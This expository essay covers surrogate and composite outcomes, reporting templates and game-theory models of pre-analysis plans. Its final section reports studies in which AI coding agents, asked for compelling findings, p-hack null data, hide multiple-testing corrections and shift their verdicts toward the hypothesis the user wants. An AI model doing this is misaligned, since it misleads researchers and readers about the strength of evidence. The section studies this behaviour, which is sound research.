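Triglycerides are a *surrogate outcome*, a measurement that stands in for something patients care about, such as a heart attack or an early death. Surrogates usually respond sooner and in more people, so a trial that uses them can be smaller and shorter. They are very common in some fields. Of 192 trials that compared statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, with other drugs, 189 reported only surrogates (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007, *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*).

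A surrogate can even make a harmful treatment look beneficial. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are associated with a higher risk of death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. The investigators reported in 1989 that 7.7% of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.0% of those on placebo. Investigators who had registered irregular heartbeats as their outcome could have followed their plan perfectly and declared the drugs a success.

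Surrogate outcomes, such as blood test results, are sometimes appropriate, because requiring trials to measure deaths could delay a useful drug for years. Their value depends on evidence from earlier trials that treatments which improve the surrogate also improve what patients care about. A plan can specify all five elements of a complete outcome definition for a blood test and still lack that evidence, because those elements only describe how to measure the outcome.

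### Composite outcomes

A *composite outcome* counts patients who have at least one of several events. Suppose the investigators in the invented trial registered "death, overnight hospital admission or unplanned clinic visit within 12 months" as their primary outcome. They analysed everyone randomised, and no patient had more than one kind of event.

| Event | Treated (1,000 patients) | Control (1,000 patients) | Difference |
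|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 10 | 9 | 1 more |
| Hospital admission | 18 | 27 | 9 fewer |
| Unplanned clinic visit | 72 | 114 | 42 fewer |
| Any of the three | 100 (10.0%) | 150 (15.0%) | 50 fewer |

The composite falls by a third (p ≈ 0.0007), so the investigators could accurately report that the treatment "reduces the risk of death, hospital admission or clinic visits by a third". Most readers would take this to mean that the treatment saves lives, even though there was one more death among treated patients. Clinic visits account for 42 of the 50 events avoided, and the result for hospital admissions is the same as before (p = 0.17).

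The investigators may have had a good reason to combine the events. With 80% power, detecting a one-third fall in deaths from 0.9% would take about 13,000 patients per group, while detecting a one-third fall in the composite from 15% would take about 700. A composite also avoids the multiple testing problem described earlier, since there is only one main result. It becomes misleading when the events differ greatly in importance and the mildest is the most common.

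This is easy to fix if the template has a row for each event. On ClinicalTrials.gov, a sponsor who registered only the composite could enter the bottom row of the table as the primary result. The deaths would appear in a separate part of the entry, but a reader might never learn how many of the avoided events were clinic visits.

### Core outcome sets

A *core outcome set* is a minimum list of outcomes that every trial in a condition should measure and report. Patients, clinicians and researchers usually draw it up together, often with a repeated questionnaire like the one used to develop CONSORT. Sponsors can add outcomes, but they can't leave out an inconvenient one without departing from a public list. A core set with separate entries for deaths and hospital admissions would have exposed the problem with the composite above.

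A template's contents depend partly on who chooses them. In the early 1990s, researchers and clinicians agreed on a core set of outcomes for rheumatoid arthritis that included pain, disability and the number of swollen joints. In 2002, patients joined the conferences of OMERACT, an international group that works on outcomes in rheumatology, and pointed out that the set omitted fatigue. OMERACT later recommended that trials measure it too. Until then, investigators could report every core outcome faithfully without mentioning a symptom that patients considered important.

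Core outcome sets are better at preventing omission than misleading emphasis. A sponsor can measure everything on the list and still choose a favourable composite or surrogate as its primary outcome. Core sets also don't restrict the choice of doses or margins. They do let people other than the sponsor write part of the template, but those people make mistakes too, and everyone who uses the template repeats them.

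### Trans fat on US food labels

Trans fat raises the risk of heart disease, and since 2006 the Food and Drug Administration has required food manufacturers to declare it on the nutrition label in grams per serving. Manufacturers must declare any amount below 0.5 g as zero, the same cut-off as for total and saturated fat. A biscuit with 1.6 g of trans fat per 100 g has 0.48 g in a 30 g serving, so its label lists 0 g. Someone who eats four servings consumes about 1.9 g, which is close to the World Health Organization's recommended daily limit of 1% of energy (about 2.2 g in a 2,000-calorie diet).

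The serving size can determine whether the label shows any of the fat. The agency sets a reference amount for each type of food, which is 30 g for biscuits, but manufacturers must convert it into whole pieces. If one biscuit weighs between 50% and 67% of the reference amount, the manufacturer may declare either one or two as a serving. The regulation therefore allows two different labels for an 18 g biscuit made to the same recipe. A serving of one contains 0.29 g of the fat, and the label shows 0 g. A serving of two contains 0.58 g, which the manufacturer must round to 0.5 g.

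A careful shopper could avoid this problem by checking the ingredient list for partially hydrogenated oil, the main source of artificial trans fat. In 2015 the agency decided that this oil was no longer generally recognised as safe, and most manufacturers had to stop using it by 2018, which removed most of the trans fat from food. The agency also revised the label in 2016 and updated many reference amounts, some of which had been based on surveys of what people ate in the 1970s and 1980s, but it kept the 0.5 g cut-off for declaring trans fat.

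### Performance scenarios in EU investment documents

Since January 2018, European Union law has required firms that sell certain packaged investments to give retail investors a short *key information document*. It includes four *performance scenarios* (stress, unfavourable, moderate and favourable), which estimate what an investor might get back. The Commission's original rules, Delegated Regulation 2017/653, prescribed a formula that, for many products, based the last three scenarios on returns from roughly the previous five years. In early 2018 those years covered a long rise in share prices and left out the crash of 2008. If a fund had gained an average of 12% a year, the formula carried roughly that rate forward, and the moderate scenario showed €10,000 growing to about €17,600 after five years, before costs. A rate of 6% a year would have given about €13,400.

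In the month the documents came into use, the United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority warned that some scenarios might be too optimistic. It allowed firms to add an explanation, but they still had to print the prescribed figures, even if they considered them misleading. The Commission's revised rules, Delegated Regulation 2021/2268, took effect in January 2023. For most funds, firms must now use at least ten years of results and take the moderate scenario from the median, so one good run in the market has less effect on the forecast.

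### Are faults in public templates easier to correct?

Faults in public templates are easier to find. Anyone could discover the trans fat problem by reading the regulation and multiplying by the number of servings. An analyst could find the problem with performance scenarios by putting a few years of share prices into the published formula. But two researchers had to read every report and compare the doses with the medical evidence to find the dosing problems in antipsychotic trials. Even then, they could not show that a different dose would have changed the result without someone repeating the trial.

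One correction to a public template also reaches everyone who uses it. When the European Commission changed its formula, thousands of funds had to change their figures. A reviewer who persuades a sponsor to use the right dose of risperidone corrects only that trial, and the next sponsor can make the same mistake or a different one.

A regulator may take a long time to correct a known fault. The optimistic scenarios lasted for five years after the British warning, although the original EU law had called for a review by the end of 2018. The cut-off for trans fat has lasted much longer. Changing an official form usually takes consultation, legal drafting and time for companies to adapt, and some companies may prefer the form as it is. In the meantime, a company can answer its critics that it followed the rules. A sponsor that chose its own dose or margin doesn't have that excuse, and could change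 its choice in the next trial without asking anyone.

A mistake in a public template is therefore better than one in a presenter's own choices only if somebody is responsible for finding it and has the power to fix it. Scheduled revision helps, particularly if reviewers check the template against later outcomes. For example, if the performance scenarios worked as intended, about half of investments should do better than their moderate scenario over many periods, and a regulator could check this every few years. A sponsor's choice of comparator can't be checked in a similar way, because usually nobody runs the trial with a fairer comparator.

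## When does committing in advance bind a self-interested presenter?

A sponsor that registers an unfair comparison and follows its plan exactly has committed itself, but its readers are no better off. Two game theory models from economics seem to give opposite answers about whether commitment helps readers. In one, a reader learns much more from an analyst who commits to a plan before seeing the results. In the other, a prosecutor who commits to an investigation beforehand gets a rational judge to convict twice as many people as are guilty.

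### A trial at two sites

Kasy and Spiess (2024), in *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans*, model an analyst who reports statistics to a reader, such as a drug company reporting to a regulator or a researcher reporting to an editor. The analyst always wants a favourable decision. He can leave statistics out, but he can't falsify the ones he reports. The reader can't tell whether he is hiding a missing statistic or never had it. If she knew exactly which statistics he had, she could prevent selective reporting by refusing every claim until he reported them all.

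The game has four steps:

1. The reader announces a rule for turning reports into decisions.
2. The analyst, who may know things that the reader doesn't, sends her a message. This is the pre-analysis plan.
3. The analyst sees the data and chooses which statistics to report.
4. The reader applies her rule.

In the main example, an analyst tests one treatment at two sites. Each site gives an estimate that varies around the true effect with a standard error of 1. The reader wants no more than a 5% chance of accepting a useless treatment, so if she has an estimate from only one site, she accepts the treatment when that estimate is above 1.645. If she has both estimates, she adds them, divides by √2 and applies the same threshold. Site 1 produces data with probability 0.9 and site 2 with probability 0.5, independently. Both sites therefore have data 45% of the time, exactly one does 50% of the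 time, and neither does 5% of the time.

Suppose the treatment does nothing, and the reader naively assumes that the results she receives are the only ones. When both sites have data, the analyst can report the better one. The chance that at least one estimate is above 1.645 is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. He can also report both, which raises the rate to about 11% because the combined result is sometimes significant when neither estimate is significant alone. When only one site has data, he has nothing to choose from, and the rate is 5%. Across all cases, the reader accepts the useless treatment about 7.5% of the time.

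She could protect herself by accepting a claim only when the analyst reports both sites. Her false-positive rate would then be 0.45 × 5%, or 2.25%, but she would reject every treatment for which one site produced no data. Or she could rely on site 1 alone, which would give a rate of 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5%. Without a plan, this is the best she can do under some beliefs about the treatment, such as when she expects a true effect of 0.3.

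With a plan, the analyst tells her which sites have data before he sees any results. She then requires an estimate from every site he named and applies the ordinary 5% test to the estimates. Her false-positive rate is 5% whenever at least one site has data, and 4.75% overall.

| Reader's rule | Accepts a useless treatment | Accepts a treatment with a true effect of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Test whatever the analyst reports | 7.5% | 36% |
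| Accept only if he reports both sites | 2.25% | 18% |
| Use site 1 only | 4.5% | 23% |
| Require every site named in his plan | 4.75% | 31% |

The plan recovers most of the naive rule's ability to detect a real effect while keeping false positives below 5%. The differences grow with the number of sites. Kasy and Spiess also consider ten sites, whose probabilities of having data are evenly spaced from 0.5 to 0.9. The naive reader then accepts a useless treatment almost half the time. A reader who insists on all ten estimates hardly ever accepts anything, because all ten sites have data only about 2.4% of the time.

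The analyst has a selfish reason to write an honest plan. If both sites have data and the true effect is 1, the combined test has a 41% chance of success and a single site has 26%, so he does best by naming both. If only site 1 has data, naming both would guarantee failure. These incentives hold only while he doesn't know the results. If he could write the plan afterwards, he would name whichever of the two sites had come out well, and his false-positive rate would go back to 11%.

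### What can a reader enforce?

Kasy and Spiess prove that a reader can enforce a rule only if reporting more never hurts the analyst. If the analyst has statistics *J*, and *a*(*I*) is the reader's decision when he reports any part *I* of them, with higher values better for him, then for a given plan her rule must satisfy *a*(*I*) ≤ *a*(*J*) for all values of the statistics. This is because the analyst will choose the report that gets him the best decision, and having more statistics to choose from can't make his best choice worse.

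Many reasonable-looking rules fail this condition. Suppose the reader approves a treatment if the average of the reported estimates is above 1. An analyst with estimates of 1.5 and 0.2 has an average of 0.85, so he leaves out the 0.2 and gets approval. In effect, the reader approves any treatment with at least one estimate above 1, even if the average of all its estimates is lower.

The second condition is that the analyst, given what he knows when he writes the plan, must expect to do at least as well with an honest plan as with any other. If he sends no message before seeing the data, the reader can't use what he knows, such as which sites are likely to work. But if they want the same thing, she doesn't need a plan, because he has no reason to mislead her. A plan helps only when the analyst has private information and his interests differ from the reader's. This supports the view of the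 economists quoted earlier who would ask for detailed plans mainly where somebody has a stake in the result.

For hypothesis tests, Kasy and Spiess also derive the best rule the reader can use. Before seeing the data, the analyst names any test he likes, provided that it is *valid*, meaning that it has at most a 5% chance of a false positive if he reports everything. If he later leaves out a statistic that the test needs, the reader fills the blank with the value least favourable to his claim. In symbols, she uses

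*b*(*X_I*, *I*) = min *t*(*X′*), over all complete data sets *X′* that agree with the reported figures *X_I*,

where *t* is the test he named. She accepts the claim only if the test would have been significant whatever the blanks contained.

Suppose the plan for the invented trial specifies an analysis of everyone randomised, but the sponsor reports only that the treatment cut admissions by 55% among completers. A reader who follows the rule assumes that the missing planned result was not significant, and she is right, since its p-value was 0.17.

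The requirement of validity also excludes a plan that a registry would accept. Suppose the sponsor had instead registered a comparison of completers with all controls, and the drug is inert. Patients who will finish the course have an admission rate of 1.3% whatever they take, while the rate for patients in general is 2.8%. With 700 completers and 950 controls, the registered test would find a significant benefit in more than half of such trials. A valid 5% test would do so in at most 5% of them, so the reader should reject the plan. But she has to recognise the flaw herself, because checking whether the sponsor followed the plan won't reveal it.

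Reading blanks this way is hard on analysts who lose data honestly. Kasy and Spiess illustrate this with an experiment that paid people to press buttons. They use forecasts from 208 academic experts as the analyst's expectations about two of the payment schemes. If the analyst knows that both schemes will produce data, his best plan has a 52% chance of detecting an effect, and a simple plan with a standard test has a 50% chance. If one scheme has only a 50% chance of producing data and the other a 70% chance, the best plan's chance of detecting an effect falls to 32%. The best simple plan, which drops the less reliable scheme, has a 26% chance. Some of this loss would occur under any rule, because there is less data, and the rest comes from never giving the analyst the benefit of the doubt.

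### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) begins with a different problem, in which a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The judge considers the two mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if the defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full outcome honestly.

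If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, every defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and the judge acquits them all. If he investigates thoroughly enough to remove all doubt, she convicts only the guilty 30%. He can get more convictions with a less thorough investigation. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The prosecutor designs an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in every seven of the innocent, so it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. An incriminated defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

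No investigation can produce more convictions than this. The judge will convict a group of people only if at least half of them are guilty, and there are just 30 guilty people. This investigation already gets all 30 convicted, along with as many innocent people as the judge will tolerate.

The judge knows that the investigation incriminates many innocent people, and she allows for this correctly. Still, she gains nothing from the investigation. If she acquitted everyone, she would give the wrong verdict in 30 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she gives just as many wrong verdicts, because she convicts 30 innocent people.

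The prosecutor gets 60 convictions because he has committed to reporting what the investigation finds, so the judge can trust his report. If he could carry out the same investigation in private and announce any outcome he liked, he would call every defendant guilty. The judge would then learn nothing from his announcements and would acquit everyone.

### Why the two models disagree

A duty to report everything prevents selective reporting in Kasy and Spiess's model, where the analyst chooses which statistics to report but has no control over which ones exist. It does not constrain the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, because he already reports everything and instead chooses what evidence will exist.

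The order of commitment also differs. Kasy and Spiess's reader moves first, committing to a rule that limits which plans the analyst may file. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the judge's decision as "noncontractible", meaning that nobody can bind her to a rule beforehand. She makes the best decision she can with the evidence she gets, and the prosecutor designs the evidence in anticipation of that decision.

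The prosecutor's investigation has a false-positive rate of 3/7, or 43%. Suppose the judge had the reader's power to announce, and stick to, a rule that she will ignore any investigation that incriminates more than 5% of innocent people. The prosecutor would then use the whole 5%, incriminating 3.5 of the 70 innocent defendants instead of 30.

| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Wrong verdicts per 100 |
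|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Complete | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Prosecutor's choice, with at most 5% of the innocent incriminated | 30 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The prosecutor commits in advance in both of the last two rows, but the judge does much better in the last row because she has set a limit on the test.

A limit on false positives covers only the comparison being tested. A company that compares its drug with too low a dose of a rival can run a valid 5% test of whether its drug beats the rival at that dose. The test is of little use to a doctor who would prescribe the rival at the proper dose. To protect that doctor, the rule would also have to specify an acceptable comparator and outcome, which takes medical knowledge as well as statistics.

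### Steering a cautious reader

Rosenthal (2026), in *Identification Design*, shows how a presenter can take advantage of a reader who tries to protect herself by being cautious about anything she hasn't seen. In his model, a researcher decides which parts of a data set to disclose to a policymaker, who knows what kind of disclosure he is getting. The policymaker considers every possibility consistent with the disclosure and chooses the policy whose worst possible result is best.

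Rosenthal's example is an observational study, in which nobody randomised the treatment. Here it is for 100 people in two groups of 50:

| | Recovered without treatment | Recovered with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Group B | 5 of 10 | 10 of 40 |
| Everyone | 5 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

The policymaker accepts that, within each group, the people who got the treatment were otherwise like those who didn't. With the full table, he can see that the treatment does harm. In group B, half of the untreated people recovered but only a quarter of the treated did, and nobody in group A recovered either way. Across the whole population, 25% would recover if nobody had the treatment and 12.5% would if everybody had it.

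Suppose the researcher publishes only the bottom row, whose figures are all true. The five untreated people who recovered might be the only ones in the study who could recover without treatment, so the worst result of treating no one is 5 recoveries per 100. By the same reasoning, the worst result of treating everyone is 10 per 100. The cautious policymaker compares 5 with 10 and chooses the harmful treatment. The comparison is unfair because most of the treated people came from group B, whose members recover more often. It would be fair if a coin toss had decided who got the treatment.

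The researcher in this example hides a good deal, but Rosenthal proves that he doesn't need to. He calls a disclosure *almost fully informative* if it conceals at most one dimension of the data, so that a reader could reconstruct everything from one suitable extra number. In treatment problems like this one, with any number of treatments, groups and outcomes, the researcher can make any treatment the cautious choice with a disclosure of this kind. Usually he can even reveal exactly how people do on the treatment he favours and leave the policymaker uncertain only about the alternatives. Considering the researcher's motives doesn't help the policymaker rule out any situation that fits the published figures, because the researcher could have made the same disclosure in all of them.

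These results assume a policymaker who looks only at worst cases. A policymaker who thought it unlikely that everyone who could recover untreated had happened to go untreated might well choose differently. But the choice of background characteristics affects real studies. Rosenthal cites a review of observational studies in a leading political science journal, in which more than 30% of the sampled studies reached statistical significance only because the researchers had adjusted for certain covariates. The researchers neither disclosed nor justified the increase in the estimated effect. He also cites an evaluation of an aid programme whose preregistered plan ruled out analyses that would have shown the programme strengthened local institutions and others that would have shown it weakened them.

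Worst-case reasoning protects Kasy and Spiess's reader because the reader rejects the claim by default, so every blank counts against the analyst. It misleads Rosenthal's policymaker, who has no default and counts a blank against each policy separately, which lets the researcher use blanks to make the alternatives look bad. If the policymaker had started from a default of not treating and asked whether the disclosed figures *prove* that treatment is better, the bottom row would not have persuaded him, because it is compatible with a treatment that lowers the recovery rate from 55% to 10%.

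### Results that nobody planned

Under the strictest version of Kasy and Spiess's rule, a reader would ignore any result that was not in the plan. Most researchers think this is too strict. Sarfati and Vilfort cite a 2023 survey in which 83% of experimental economists supported deviations from the plan if researchers disclose them, though respondents disagreed about how large the deviations should be.

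Sarfati and Vilfort's method, which gave the earlier corrected p-value for the completers, also works for confidence intervals. Researchers first describe the *deviation set*, all the results that would have led them to add the unplanned estimate. They then calculate the interval as if only data in that set could have occurred. Researchers who can describe only the part of the set near their actual data still get a valid but less precise interval.

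Correcting an interval doesn't remove every effect of the analyst's choices. Suppose an analyst plans to test site 1 and adds site 2 only if site 1 shows no significant effect. The sites are independent, so the estimate from site 2 needs no correction, and its interval is valid for someone who wants to know the size of the effect there. But if the treatment does nothing, the analyst still has a 9.75% chance of getting a significant result to report, the same as the investigators who switched tests in the earlier example. A regulator who would approve the drug based on a significant result at either site needs a stricter test.

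The correction also depends on analysts giving their reasons honestly. A self-interested analyst would give whichever reason led to the smallest correction, such as that a colleague had suggested the analysis before anyone saw the data. Sarfati and Vilfort suggest that journals could agree on a standard assumption, such as that researchers report unplanned results only when they are significant at the 5% level. Analysts would then gain less by inventing a good reason, but the assumption would over-correct some honest analysts' results.

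### When does commitment protect the reader?

Advance commitment protects a reader if the presenter commits before knowing the results, the reader or someone acting for her decides which plans are acceptable, and she counts missing planned results against the presenter's claim. Registries usually guarantee only the date of the plan. Drug regulators and the first-stage reviewers of a Registered Report can also reject a bad plan, so they are the closest real equivalents of Kasy and Spiess's reader.

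Even then, the protection depends on truthful figures. If the analyst can invent an estimate for a site that produced no data, a reader who penalises blanks gives him a reason to do so. The reader therefore needs a way to check the numbers, such as access to the data or an audit, or else penalties severe enough to deter fraud.

*Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (Jagadeesan and Viviano, 2025) models a journal whose authors can inflate their results. Greater inflation does more harm to the author, for instance by putting his reputation at greater risk, and readers take whatever the journal publishes at face value. If the journal publishes every result above a cutoff, authors whose results fall just below it will inflate them enough to pass. The journal could prevent this by judging only the study's design, as Registered Reports do, but in this model it would then waste readers' attention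 on results that don't affect anyone's decisions. The best policy is to raise the cutoff for certain publication and publish results in a band below it with some probability. Some authors still inflate their results slightly under this policy, but the journal tolerates it because the harm is small compared with the value of the results it would otherwise lose.

Jagadeesan and Viviano also find that a journal shouldn't always insist on preregistered experiments, even when they would stop manipulation completely. If experiments are expensive, researchers will run them only if they have a good chance of publication, so the journal would have to accept more results of little interest. The journal may do better by publishing cheaper studies, even though researchers can manipulate them. This argument is much weaker for drug trials, where a mistaken approval can harm many patients and the sponsor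 can afford an experiment.

The reader may also want to break her own promise once she sees the evidence. Suppose the analyst's plan names both sites, a flood destroys the data at site 2, and the estimate from site 1 is 4. If the treatment did nothing, an estimate that high would occur about three times in 100,000. The rule requires her to reject the claim, since a bad enough result at site 2 would have cancelled out the result at site 1, but she would probably be wrong to do so. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) studies the general question of whether rules that look best before the data arrive are still best afterwards, and proposes a way to identify the ones that readers can credibly be expected to follow.

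The judge has the same difficulty. She would do best to announce that she will convict only when guilt is certain, because the prosecutor would then do best to investigate completely. But if he brought her a case with a 90% chance of guilt, she would rather convict than acquit. A prosecutor who expects this has no reason to investigate completely.

An exception does little harm if the plan contains it from the start. The analyst could register a test that accepts either a combined result above the usual threshold or an estimate of at least 4 from site 1 alone, with the combined threshold raised very slightly to keep false positives at 5%. An exception that the reader adds afterwards is more dangerous, because analysts will come to expect it. If the reader regularly accepts a report with a missing site whenever the other site is significant, she returns to the naive rule and its 11% false-positive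 rate when both sites have data.

Real readers often fail to keep to their rules. The journal editors who declined to correct undeclared changes of outcome let authors leave blanks without penalty. The Food and Drug Administration also broke a commitment, but to the presenter's disadvantage, when it withdrew from its agreement with Amarin, although it had a scientific reason. Reputation probably helps readers keep to their rules, though Kasy and Spiess leave it out of their model, which describes a single encounter. A regulator who judges hundreds of drugs has more reason to refuse a tempting exception than a doctor who reads one paper, because later sponsors will learn what the regulator did.

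## Does a preregistered plan hold when the analyst is an AI agent?

A *coding agent* is a program built on a large language model that can read files, write and run code, and change its approach after seeing the output. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. A researcher can give one a folder of data and a question and get back a finished analysis. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites an early 2026 survey in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents.

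Few human analysts have time to run 100 versions of an analysis, but an agent can do it in minutes or hours. Each extra version adds to the chance of getting a significant result by luck.

A registration date also proves less for an agent's analysis than for a drug trial, where a plan filed before recruitment must predate the results. Agents often analyze data that existed before the plan was registered. A researcher could have an agent try 100 analyses of a public survey, after which she could register the best one and run it again. The date would be accurate, but she would have written the plan after seeing the results. She could also have the agent write the plan, making it the template author as well as the analyst.

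### Asking for a compelling finding

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich simulated a trial, with 2,000 participants, of a programme meant to help people find work. The trial measured nine outcomes, such as employment, earnings and psychological distress, after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The AI agents analysing the data could choose the outcome, the measurement date, which participants to include and the details of the regression (the statistical model that estimates the effect). They were prompted for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study.

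Across about 100 simulated datasets, agents using OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result 98% of the time, compared with 88% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, 74% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for its Claude Opus 5.5. An honest analyst with one registered outcome would have found significance about 5% of the time. If the 18 combinations of outcome and date were independent, an analyst who tested each once and reported the best would have had a 60% chance of finding significance, so Luna's 98% probably also reflects the choice of participants and regression.

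The prompt invited agents to explore the data, and told them to explain their choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding. It didn't ask for anything dishonest, but it wasn't neutral, because a team that wants a compelling finding will be disappointed by a null result. The percentages describe agents under mild pressure, and might be lower if the question were plain.

Each analysis was sound on its own. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's programs on new data with no effects, the programs gave significant results between 4.1% and 5.9% of the time, about as often as a valid test should. A reviewer who checked the code for any one result would have found nothing wrong, just as the fact-checker would have approved each headline about the invented trial.

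The pattern also appears outside simulated data. Gunsilius and colleagues took data from three published experiments and either shuffled the record of who had received the treatment or added an imaginary treatment, so there was no real effect to find. Luna reported a significant result in 97% of 102 datasets.

The agents also analyzed data from a well-known 1994 study of the minimum wage, in which the economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. They were asked more explicitly this time for the "most statistically compelling finding" they could justify. In almost 98% of its runs, Luna tried an analysis before writing any reusable script. The agents chose each measure of employment at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result as when it didn't. But they still often chose one measure, the number of full-time-equivalent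 staff excluding managers, when another gave a more significant result, so significance wasn't their only criterion.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, declined to lead with the most compelling result on the same task, on the grounds that choosing the smallest p-value from about 30 would overstate the evidence. Its choice of analysis hardly depended on significance. It mentioned the original study in 18.7% of its runs, so it may have known which analysis economists would expect, but disguising the data made little difference. Its restraint on this task was a poor guide to its behaviour on another, since it reported a significant result in 74% of the simulated trials.

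### When the verdict changes but the estimates don't

An agent can also mislead without searching for a better estimate. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) divides an analysis into a *design layer*, where the analyst chooses the data, measures and models that produce the estimates, and a *verdict layer*, where the analyst decides whether those estimates support the hypothesis. A decision rule settles the verdict layer in advance.

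Alizadeh and colleagues asked two AI agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5, to use international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as unemployment benefits. Seventy-three human research teams had already done the same task. Each agent had to write a plan before running any analysis, carry it out, and conclude that the hypothesis had support, lacked support or could not be tested. The researchers ran each agent 20 times with each of three prompts.

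The neutral prompt described the task and warned the agents not to tune their results. The second prompt added that the agent believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The third told the agent to try other defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

| Prompt | Claude Code runs that concluded "support" | Codex runs that concluded "support" |
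|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| States a belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Asks for supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The neutral verdicts were much like those of the 72 human teams, 8 of which concluded that the hypothesis had support. Stating a belief shifted some choices of countries and models, but the average estimate stayed almost the same for both agents.

That may be a recent development. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated another experiment on the same question, in which agents played researchers who were for or against immigration. With the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found significant negative effects and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found significant positive effects. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned opinion. Results about a particular model can go out of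 date within months, as the percentages in this section probably will.

Explicitly asking Claude Code for supporting results raised its rate of "support" conclusions from 10% to 90%, but changed its estimates much less. The share of estimates that were negative and significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Someone who read only the conclusions would have thought that the evidence had reversed, even though the estimates showed little difference.

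#### Did the missing decision rule cause the change?

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to Claude Code leaving out its decision rule. With the neutral prompt, it included a rule in 11 of 20 plans and quoted a rule from the plan in 10 conclusions. When asked for supporting results, it included a rule in 8 plans and quoted one in only 2 conclusions. In at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule, it concluded that the hypothesis had support.

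This can't be the whole explanation, because verdicts also shifted among the runs that had a rule. None of the 11 runs with a rule concluded "support" under the neutral prompt, but at least 6 of the 8 did when the prompt requested supporting results. Some of the rules were easier to satisfy. Six of the neutral plans required a minimum number of outcomes to show the predicted effect, compared with only two plans under the new prompt. The agent had read the request before writing its plan, so the request could influence the rule as well as the verdict. In three runs, the agent loosened its criteria more openly, for example by treating a result with a p-value of 0.10 as support.

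None of Codex's 20 neutral plans contained an explicit decision rule, yet the request for supporting results raised its "support" verdicts only from 3 to 5. This is further evidence that a missing rule isn't enough to make an agent give the verdict the user wants. It leaves the agent free to do so, but agents differ in how readily they do.

The task required every plan to specify several items, including the countries, survey years, outcomes, control variables, model and sensitivity checks, but it did not require a decision rule. An agent could therefore complete every required item and still decide afterwards what would count as support.

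A researcher could close this gap by writing the rule herself and having code apply it to the agent's estimates. Claude Code wrote suitable rules in some of its neutral plans, such as requiring at least four of the six outcomes to have negative coefficients with p below 0.05. Because the estimates changed little, a fixed rule would probably have produced similar verdicts with and without the request. The rule would also have to specify which estimate counts for each outcome, since an agent that has run 50 models could otherwise choose the six most favourable.

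Human verdicts can also diverge from the estimates. In the original study of the 73 teams, which Alizadeh and colleagues cite, the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. But nobody asked those teams to favour the hypothesis, so there is no human figure to compare with the jump from 10% to 90%.

### How many analyses did the agents plan and run?

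Alizadeh and colleagues also compared the number of models in each neutral plan with the number that the agent ran.

| | Models planned, on average | Models run, on average | Range of models run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 20.3 | 52.9 | 14 to 107 |
| Codex | 18.6 | 17.9 | 2 to 58 |

Claude Code exceeded its planned number of models in every run. Codex came close to its plan on average, but its runs varied widely, and three produced only two models each. Human teams planned 9.8 models on average and ran about 1.8 times as many.

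Extra models aren't necessarily deviations. The researchers calculated the planned number by multiplying the number of outcomes by the number of immigration measures, so it leaves out the sensitivity checks that many plans also included. For example, 90% of Claude Code's plans called for repeating the analysis with one country removed each time. Running more models can also make a result more trustworthy if the agent reports them all. The agents in this study had to submit a table of their estimates, so Alizadeh and colleagues could see that Claude Code's verdicts had changed much more than its results.

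### Can agents correct for their own searches?

An agent that has run many tests could count them and apply a stricter significance threshold, as a careful human would. In the simulated trials, Sol, Sonnet and Opus applied some correction to nearly all of their significant findings, adjusting for a median of 312 to 378 tests by their own count. Luna did so for only 58%.

The agents rarely reported these corrections prominently. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked for the p-value of the chosen finding, no agent gave the corrected one. In the opening of their written reports, agents gave the corrected figure for only 7% to 25% of the significant findings, depending on the agent. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph usually wouldn't learn that the finding was no longer significant after correction, though one who read to the end might.

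Even if an agent honestly counts its analyses, the count is an unreliable basis for correcting its p-value. On the minimum wage data, Sol counted 26 analyses and applied a standard adjustment, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When Gunsilius and colleagues shuffled the data 200 times and ran Sol again, its count ranged from 12 to 1,252. The agent counts only the tests it ran on the data in front of it, but different data might have led it to run others, so the size of the correction depends partly on luck.

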